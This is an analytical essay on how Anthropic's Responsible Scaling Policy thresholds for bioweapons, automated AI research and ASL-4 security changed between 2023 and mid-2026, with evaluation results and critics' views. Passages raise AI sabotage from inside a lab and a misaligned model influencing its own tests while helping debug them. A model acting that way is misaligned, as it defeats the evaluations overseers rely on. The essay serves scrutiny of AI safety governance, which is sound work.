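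Commenting on a copy of the Obsolete article on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader wondered whether the promise had taken effect at all, since Anthropic had only treated Opus 4 as though it needed ASL-3 and so perhaps had not technically trained an ASL-3 model. This defence is weak because the 2023 promise took effect when a model triggered the ASL-3 evaluations, which Anthropic intended to trigger before a model was actually dangerous. They were supposed to catch models that the company could not rule out as dangerous. Anthropic never ran the 2023 procedure on Opus 4, so it is impossible to be certain, but the model's results on the virus tasks suggest that it would have triggered at least some of the evaluations.

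Anthropic therefore followed its current rules but did not do what it had promised in 2023. Whether it broke a promise depends on whether a company can release itself from a promise by revising the document that contains it.

### Whether Anthropic changed it openly

Lovely also corrected what he had written about disclosure. He added that Anthropic's web page of past versions did not explicitly flag the change, but a marked-up PDF linked from the page discussed it. A reader of Obsolete told him that the changelog at the end of version 2.1 also mentioned it. Anthropic had therefore disclosed the change, although Lovely, a journalist writing about this exact promise, did not at first point his readers to the disclosure.

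Lovely had asked Anthropic what a commitment was worth if the company could reverse it without public scrutiny. The spokesperson rejected the idea that Anthropic could update the policy at any time, and said that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, which the board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This procedure prevents the two officials from changing the policy by themselves, but it doesn't address Lovely's question about public scrutiny, because the board can approve a change without the public noticing.

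Lovely also doubted how well the trust was working. *TIME* had reported in 2024 that it would appoint three of Anthropic's five directors by that November, but in May 2025 the company's website listed only four directors in total. Anthropic had not answered his question about this when he published. He wanted the company to flag clearly any change big enough to need the trust's approval. (The policy requires only that Anthropic consult it.)

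Other critics cared more about the word "commitment" than about where Anthropic had announced the change. One forum commenter argued that treating commitments as changeable whenever the company sees fit seems to "cheapen the term", and doubted that Anthropic would uphold the rest of the policy. The commenter did not mind people reading the policy as a provisional statement of good intentions, as long as nobody mistook it for a promise. Another reader, more sympathetic to Anthropic, suggested that the 2023 policy might have been just its best plan at the time. Lovely replied that the text said "commit". He was bothered mainly by the precedent, and called the change itself "small potatoes" next to what other AI companies had recently done.

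The critics' point about the word is a good one, because supporters had used the promise to defend the policy. When version 1.0 was debated, a critic complained that apart from its security rules, the policy set no real conditions for when Anthropic would stop. Hubinger answered that the company was committed to developing such conditions by the time it reached ASL-3. Another defender agreed that the section on ASL-4 was "an IOU". People who accepted the policy partly because of that promise had reason to expect a prominent announcement when Anthropic changed it.

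### Whether the replacement protects less

Anthropic had given two reasons for not defining tests far in advance, and its experience with Opus 4 supports both. In March 2025, it had argued that thresholds do not come grouped in levels. Opus 4 was close to CBRN-3 but well short of AI R&D-4, so it did not fit a single level. In October 2024, Anthropic had argued that its most accurate tests change too often for the board to approve them beforehand. By May 2025, the file-cleaning test was too easy to rule anything out, and even 3.7 Sonnet beat the experts' average on a multiple-choice virology test. If Anthropic had fixed its CBRN-4 tests in 2023, they would probably have been nearly useless by the time it needed them.

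Still, Anthropic could have updated its tests often and published each set before running it. Dropping the promise makes the company's conclusions harder for outsiders to check, though it does not directly weaken the protections on any model.

One commenter in the forum asked what use the thresholds were when Anthropic had not defined the ASL-4 Standard they required. The thresholds do have some use, since Anthropic could not properly release a model past CBRN-4 until it had described the safeguards. But until then, nobody outside the company could judge whether those safeguards would be strong enough.

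The exchange about AI R&D-4 exposed a more serious gap. An Anthropic employee conceded that the terminology was confusing but wrote that CBRN-4 and AI R&D-4 would both require further protections. A critic pointed out that AI R&D-4 required only ASL-3 security, which Opus 4 already had. If a later model with the same protections crossed AI R&D-4, it would need an affirmative case about misaligned goals but no further security or protection against misuse. The critic was possibly even more worried about misuse at that level than about misalignment.

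The critic read the policy correctly. Anthropic's view of the danger helps explain the policy. The company wrote in version 2.2 that the risks at AI R&D-4 mostly involve AI systems sabotaging its work from the inside, and an affirmative case addresses that. But an automated researcher would also be useful to anyone who wanted to speed up a reckless AI project, and Anthropic built the classifiers on Opus 4 to block help with weapons, not with AI research.

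Another commenter thought Anthropic should have put the threshold at the two-to-eight-hour checkpoint. The commenter believed that models were already about there and that ASL-3 was a reasonable precaution for that level, but not for an endless supply of automated researchers. An earlier threshold would also have given Anthropic practice in applying its policy before the stakes rose. Opus 4's checkpoint results fit this estimate fairly well, since it scored above the required mark on one test and reached 40% on another that required 50%. Opus 4 was already under ASL-3, so the proposal would not have changed its security. The benefit would have come later, when Anthropic would have needed separate and presumably stricter safeguards for a model that could replace its junior staff.

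### Version 2.2 and insiders

Anthropic had also narrowed the ASL-3 Security Standard on May 14, eight days before releasing Opus 4 under it. Until then, the standard had covered theft by all employees except "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In version 2.2, Anthropic excluded all insiders compromised by a state and all "sophisticated" insiders, meaning people who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. The standard therefore no longer covered the employees best placed to steal a model. Anthropic argued that there were few such people and that would-be weapon-makers were more likely to get around its safeguards with a universal jailbreak than with stolen weights. It described the change on its updates page as a minor revision. A commenter on the forum copy of the Obsolete article complained that Anthropic had "quietly weakened" its security requirements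 about a week earlier, and Lovely replied that this was a more significant retreat than the one he had reported. "Quietly" is a little unfair, since Anthropic published the change with its reasons. The timing is harder to defend, because Anthropic relaxed the requirement just before it had to meet it and did not explain the timing in the changelog. The rule that a second person must approve access to the weights gives some protection against a single dishonest employee, but version 2.2 no longer required Anthropic to show that it could stop one who had such access.

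## What became of the thresholds after Claude Opus 4

Anthropic kept the March 2025 thresholds for almost eleven months. In that time it did not find that any model had crossed CBRN-4, AI R&D-4 or AI R&D-5, but it had trouble ruling this out for its last two flagship models of the period.

### Ruling out AI R&D-4

By November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 under the ASL-3 Standard, benchmarks were no longer enough to determine whether a model might replace an entry-level researcher. Opus 4.5 had roughly reached the scores below which Anthropic had planned to simply rule this out, though it had barely passed them. Anthropic therefore also surveyed 18 employees who were among the heaviest users of the model in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. None believed that Opus 4.5 could fully automate an entry-level, remote-only research or engineering job. Anthropic also judged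 that the model would struggle to stay on course for several weeks, weigh situations broadly and work with colleagues.

Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 and exceeded most of the limits on short tasks. Anthropic surveyed 16 employees, and again none thought the model could do the whole job, even with near-future improvements to its scaffolding (the software that gives a model tools and organizes its work). But some thought the model would already be close to the threshold with powerful enough scaffolding. One automated test provided some evidence for this, as the model performed more than twice as well with an experimental scaffold as with the standard one.

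The surveys have some value because people who use a model all day are well placed to notice its weaknesses, but they were small and, as with Opus 4, every respondent worked for Anthropic. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, most of the autonomy tests were saturated, meaning the model scored too well for them to be informative, and Anthropic based its conclusion mainly on the 16 survey answers.

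In the first part of his review of the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reacted to the reliance on a survey with "Yikes". In the second part, he agreed with releasing the model under ASL-3 but thought Anthropic's process was breaking down and was not on track to reliably give the right answer for Opus 5.

Anthropic wrote on its updates page that confidently ruling out the AI R&D-4 threshold was becoming increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It also disclosed in the Opus 4.6 system card that its staff had used the model extensively, under time pressure, to debug the software that tested it and to analyse the results. Anthropic didn't consider this a significant risk, because it had found no sign of dangerous goals in the model, but it acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence its own tests this way.

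### From affirmative case to Sabotage Risk Report

Anthropic's solution was to meet the requirements of the AI R&D-4 threshold without deciding whether a model had crossed it. The threshold required ASL-3 security, which Opus 4.5 already had, and an affirmative case. In the Opus 4.5 system card, Anthropic committed to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, with each report meeting the standard for an affirmative case. Anthropic would then comply with the policy whether or not a model had crossed the threshold, and it no longer expected its AI R&D-4 tests to be "load-bearing".

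Anthropic had already published such a report for Opus 4 and believed the report would have met the requirement for that model. It did not write a full affirmative case for Opus 4.5, the first model for which the simple rule-out failed. It carried out a preliminary audit, found less misaligned behaviour than in any other recent frontier model, and wrote that it could make at least as strong an argument as it had for Opus 4.

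Anthropic prepared a Sabotage Risk Report for Opus 4.6 and published an external version on February 10, 2026, a few days after the model's launch. The company maintained that the model had not crossed the threshold.

This was a sensible precaution, and the March 2025 revision had made it practical. If Anthropic had kept version 2.0's expectation of security against states and made it a rule, a written report would not have been enough. The company would have had to either rule out the threshold on weak evidence or build much stronger security.

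### Ruling out CBRN-4

Anthropic did not have that option for CBRN-4, because the safeguards it would require did not exist. In the most informative test, people with PhD-level expertise wrote a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. One group had the model, and the control group had only the internet. Deloitte designed the trial and the scoring. Anthropic wrote that it had set two warning levels beforehand: a score more than twice the control group's, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of a possible 18.

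| Model | Mean score (out of 1) | Score relative to control group | Mean critical failures (out of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.403 | 1.32 times | 9.57 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.498 | 1.82 times | 8.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.668 | 1.97 times | 5.8 |
| Warning mark | None | More than 2 times | Fewer than 4.5 |

Opus 4.5 stayed under the first mark by a hair. The figures imply a control-group score of about 0.339, and if that group had scored half a percentage point lower, the factor would have reached 2. (The raw scores of Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 are not directly comparable, because participants had two days in the earlier trial and four in the later one.)

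Anthropic called the marks highly conservative. One critical failure would probably ruin a protocol, and the participants averaged almost six. Writing a protocol may also be a poor guide to success in a laboratory. These are good reasons not to treat a factor of 2 as proof of danger, but they don't make 1.97 good evidence of safety. Anthropic also reserved the right to change the marks later.

The other biology results were mixed:

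- Opus 4.5 exceeded the lower bound on three of the six computational tasks, the same three as earlier models.
- It scored 0.73 on a set of basic bioinformatics tasks for which human experts with PhDs scored 0.62.
- An expert who questioned it for two days found that, unlike earlier models, it produced some creative ideas for enhanced biological threats that seemed credible. Anthropic called this a preliminary early warning sign.

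In the Opus 4.5 system card, Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the CBRN-4 threshold, but that ruling this out was "less clear" than it would like. Elsewhere in the card, it described current models as "significantly far away" from the threshold, which is hard to reconcile with that uncertainty.

Opus 4.6 did better than its predecessor on most of the biology tasks but was slightly less helpful in the expert trial, where its users made slightly more critical errors. Anthropic again ruled out CBRN-4 and again described the result as less clear than it wanted. Part of the difficulty was that Anthropic did not know how to measure the threshold, which it had set in March 2025. It interpreted the threshold as the ability to raise a second-tier state bioweapons program to the level of a first-tier one, and it had limited knowledge of such programs, partly because of restrictions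 on access to information.

This fits poorly with the rule that Anthropic must treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it can show that it hasn't. Anthropic's evidence suggests that Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were probably below CBRN-4, but it is much more doubtful that the evidence showed they were far enough below.

### The ASL-4 Standard

Anthropic never published the ASL-4 Standard. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment on the website of the research organization GovAI, that the ASL-4 standards "were never clearly defined" and that version 3.0 removed the references to them. The closest thing to a definition was a short phrase in version 2.1 about protecting model weights against state-level adversaries.

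By Anthropic's own account, no model had reached the thresholds that required the safeguards, so it did not miss its deadline for describing them. But the deadline depended on a finding that only Anthropic could make, and by late 2025 that finding was largely a matter of judgement. Williams and Freund report that one argument for rewriting the policy was that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so would have meant very costly safeguards or even a pause. Such an incentive can matter even if everyone acts in good faith when a result is as close as 1.97 against 2.

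In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic explained that it had intentionally left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined until it knew more. It could have made ASL-4 and ASL-5 easy to meet, but thought this would go against the spirit of the policy. To show how hard adequate standards would be to meet, it cited the research organization RAND, whose security level 5, meant to stop the most capable state institutions, is "currently not possible". The example is a level too high, because Williams and Freund equate ASL-4 security with RAND's level 4, and version 2.1 had mentioned anything stronger only as a possibility for AI R&D-5.

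Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives a second reason, calling lists of specific controls for future models "overly rigid". That is a fair objection to version 1.0, but since version 2.0 the ASL-3 Standard had mostly described the results Anthropic had to achieve, and the company could have written ASL-4 the same way.

### How version 3.0 treated each threshold

Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026. For each threshold, Anthropic now lists its own plans, which it expects to carry out whatever its competitors do, and separately recommends what the whole industry should do. It does not commit to following the industry recommendations on its own.

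| Threshold in 2.1 | Successor in 3.0 | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation to the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Non-novel chemical and biological weapons; nearly the same ability | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| CBRN-4 | Novel chemical and biological weapons, with potential damage far beyond COVID-19 | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses; advice to policymakers on specific threats | The same kind of argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security around RAND's level 4 |
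| AI R&D-4 | None; a new category, high-stakes sabotage, covers part of the same risk | Describe abilities, behaviour, monitoring and overall risk in regular Risk Reports | A strong argument that AI systems won't carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely |
| AI R&D-5 | Automated R&D in key domains, with tests for AI research only at first | Research on extreme security, full logging of AI development, alignment assessments, better red-teaming and externally reviewed Risk Reports | Strong arguments about outside attackers, malicious insiders and misaligned models, probably with security around RAND's level 4 |

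Anthropic preserved CBRN-3 more fully than the other thresholds, keeping both the capability it described and the protections already in place. However, Anthropic dropped nuclear and radiological weapons from both weapons thresholds, and Williams and Freund found no explanation for this in the new policy.

Anthropic had expected to require a new set of safeguards for CBRN-4, but now planned to extend the existing ones to more uses instead. Security against states became a recommendation. So did security for AI R&D-5, for which version 2.1 had required at least ASL-4 security.

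According to Williams and Freund, a single threshold replaced the two AI research thresholds, using Anthropic's previous definition of AI R&D-5. In practice, this removed the AI R&D-4 threshold and the commitment to make an affirmative case for it. The sabotage category partly replaces them and may apply earlier, because it covers any heavily used system with enough access and autonomy that serious sabotage is plausible. But the obligation is weaker, because Anthropic must analyse the remaining risk and explain whether the benefits justify it, whereas an affirmative case had to explain how the company had reduced the risk to acceptable levels. Anthropic also only "expects" to meet the industry standard. This reversed, after eleven months, its March 2025 change from an expectation to a commitment.

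Anthropic may still delay a model that crosses the threshold that replaced AI R&D-5. If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. It will also delay if its competitors all have strong safety measures and it has yet to match them. Otherwise, crossing the threshold does not oblige it to stop.

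### Anthropic's reasons and two outside assessments

Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was that a company that stops alone may let less careful developers set the pace. The thresholds themselves were another reason. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing one would persuade governments and other companies to act, but it found preset levels "far more ambiguous" than expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them wasn't enough to show that the risk was high. It had also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

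The experience with Opus 4.5 and 4.6 supports this. It is a better argument for applying safeguards before anyone is certain, as with the Sabotage Risk Report, than for making them optional. The case for optional safeguards comes from the argument about competitors, which has to be judged separately.

Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about version 3.0, then became more positive. They worried that Anthropic was now more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that its new reports still relied largely on the company grading itself. But they noted that Anthropic had not lowered any existing protection, and they preferred honesty about its constraints to commitments it would not follow. They also pointed out that the old policy already allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

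Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, judged the company more harshly, saying it had broken promises that people had relied on, had not been proactive enough about ASL-4, and had changed requirements when they were inconvenient. He too preferred an open change to a silent breach. In his view, Anthropic had already decided on Opus 4.6 mostly by asking whether its own arguments seemed reasonable, so version 3.0 formalised what it was already doing. This account fits the record on AI R&D-4 and CBRN-4, where judgement had largely replaced pass marks by February 2026. It fits the Sabotage Risk Report less well, because Anthropic did that extra work to comply with a rule it took seriously.

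### The changing test for automated research

In version 3.0, Anthropic kept the idea of two years of progress in one year but left out the 35-fold yearly estimate and the thousandfold mark. A model would cross the threshold if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the pace of AI progress or just doubling researchers' productivity, and Anthropic clarified within six weeks that it meant the pace of progress.

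Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), in force from April 2, gives two ways to cross the threshold. Either the models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or progress is twice as fast as would be expected without significant help from AI. In the second case, automation must plausibly account for much of the doubling, so that the trend could lead to further acceleration. This requirement fixes a flaw in the March 2025 definition, which measured the pace of the whole field regardless of the cause.

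Doubling the rate still means squaring the yearly growth. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain, so a year at double the rate brings an 81-fold gain.

In July, Anthropic made the second route stricter. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also requires progress to be double the fastest sustained rate seen without significant AI help, over at least three generations of models, and now requires that further acceleration seem likely. For example, if AI tools kept progress at ninefold a year when it would otherwise have slowed to threefold, that would count as a doubling under version 3.1, because nine is three squared. It would not count under version 3.4, because progress would have to reach 81-fold a year.

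Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI increasingly speeds up its own development, and a steady pace does not suggest that. The reasoning is sound, but the change means that AI could do a large part of the research without triggering this half of the test. Anthropic conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

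### Novel weapons and the finding on Opus 5

Anthropic kept version 3.0's wording on novel weapons until version 3.3 took effect on May 26, 2026. Under version 3.3, a model crosses the threshold if it can substitute for the scarce human expertise that is the main barrier to developing such weapons. This means that a well-resourced team could use the model to design and deploy a chemical or biological agent from start to finish, when it would otherwise need one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

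This returns to the working definition in version 2.1's appendix, in which new PhD biologists approach the level of a world-class program, and adds much of what it lacked. Anthropic now specifies a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programs, and compares the team's results with what the same team could do using the best AI models of 2023. Harm comparable to COVID-19 is enough, which is less than version 3.0 required, but the required ability seems higher because replacing a leading specialist is more than giving significant help. Anthropic did not strengthen its own plan for protections at this threshold.

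In July 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 did not cross the threshold for automated research. It judged the model comparable to Claude Mythos 5 in AI research and "not close" to substituting for Anthropic's research scientists and engineers. That threshold is much higher than AI R&D-4, the one Anthropic set in March 2025. A model could fall far short of replacing a whole research staff and still do the work of its most junior member, so the finding doesn't show whether Opus 5 would have crossed AI R&D-4.
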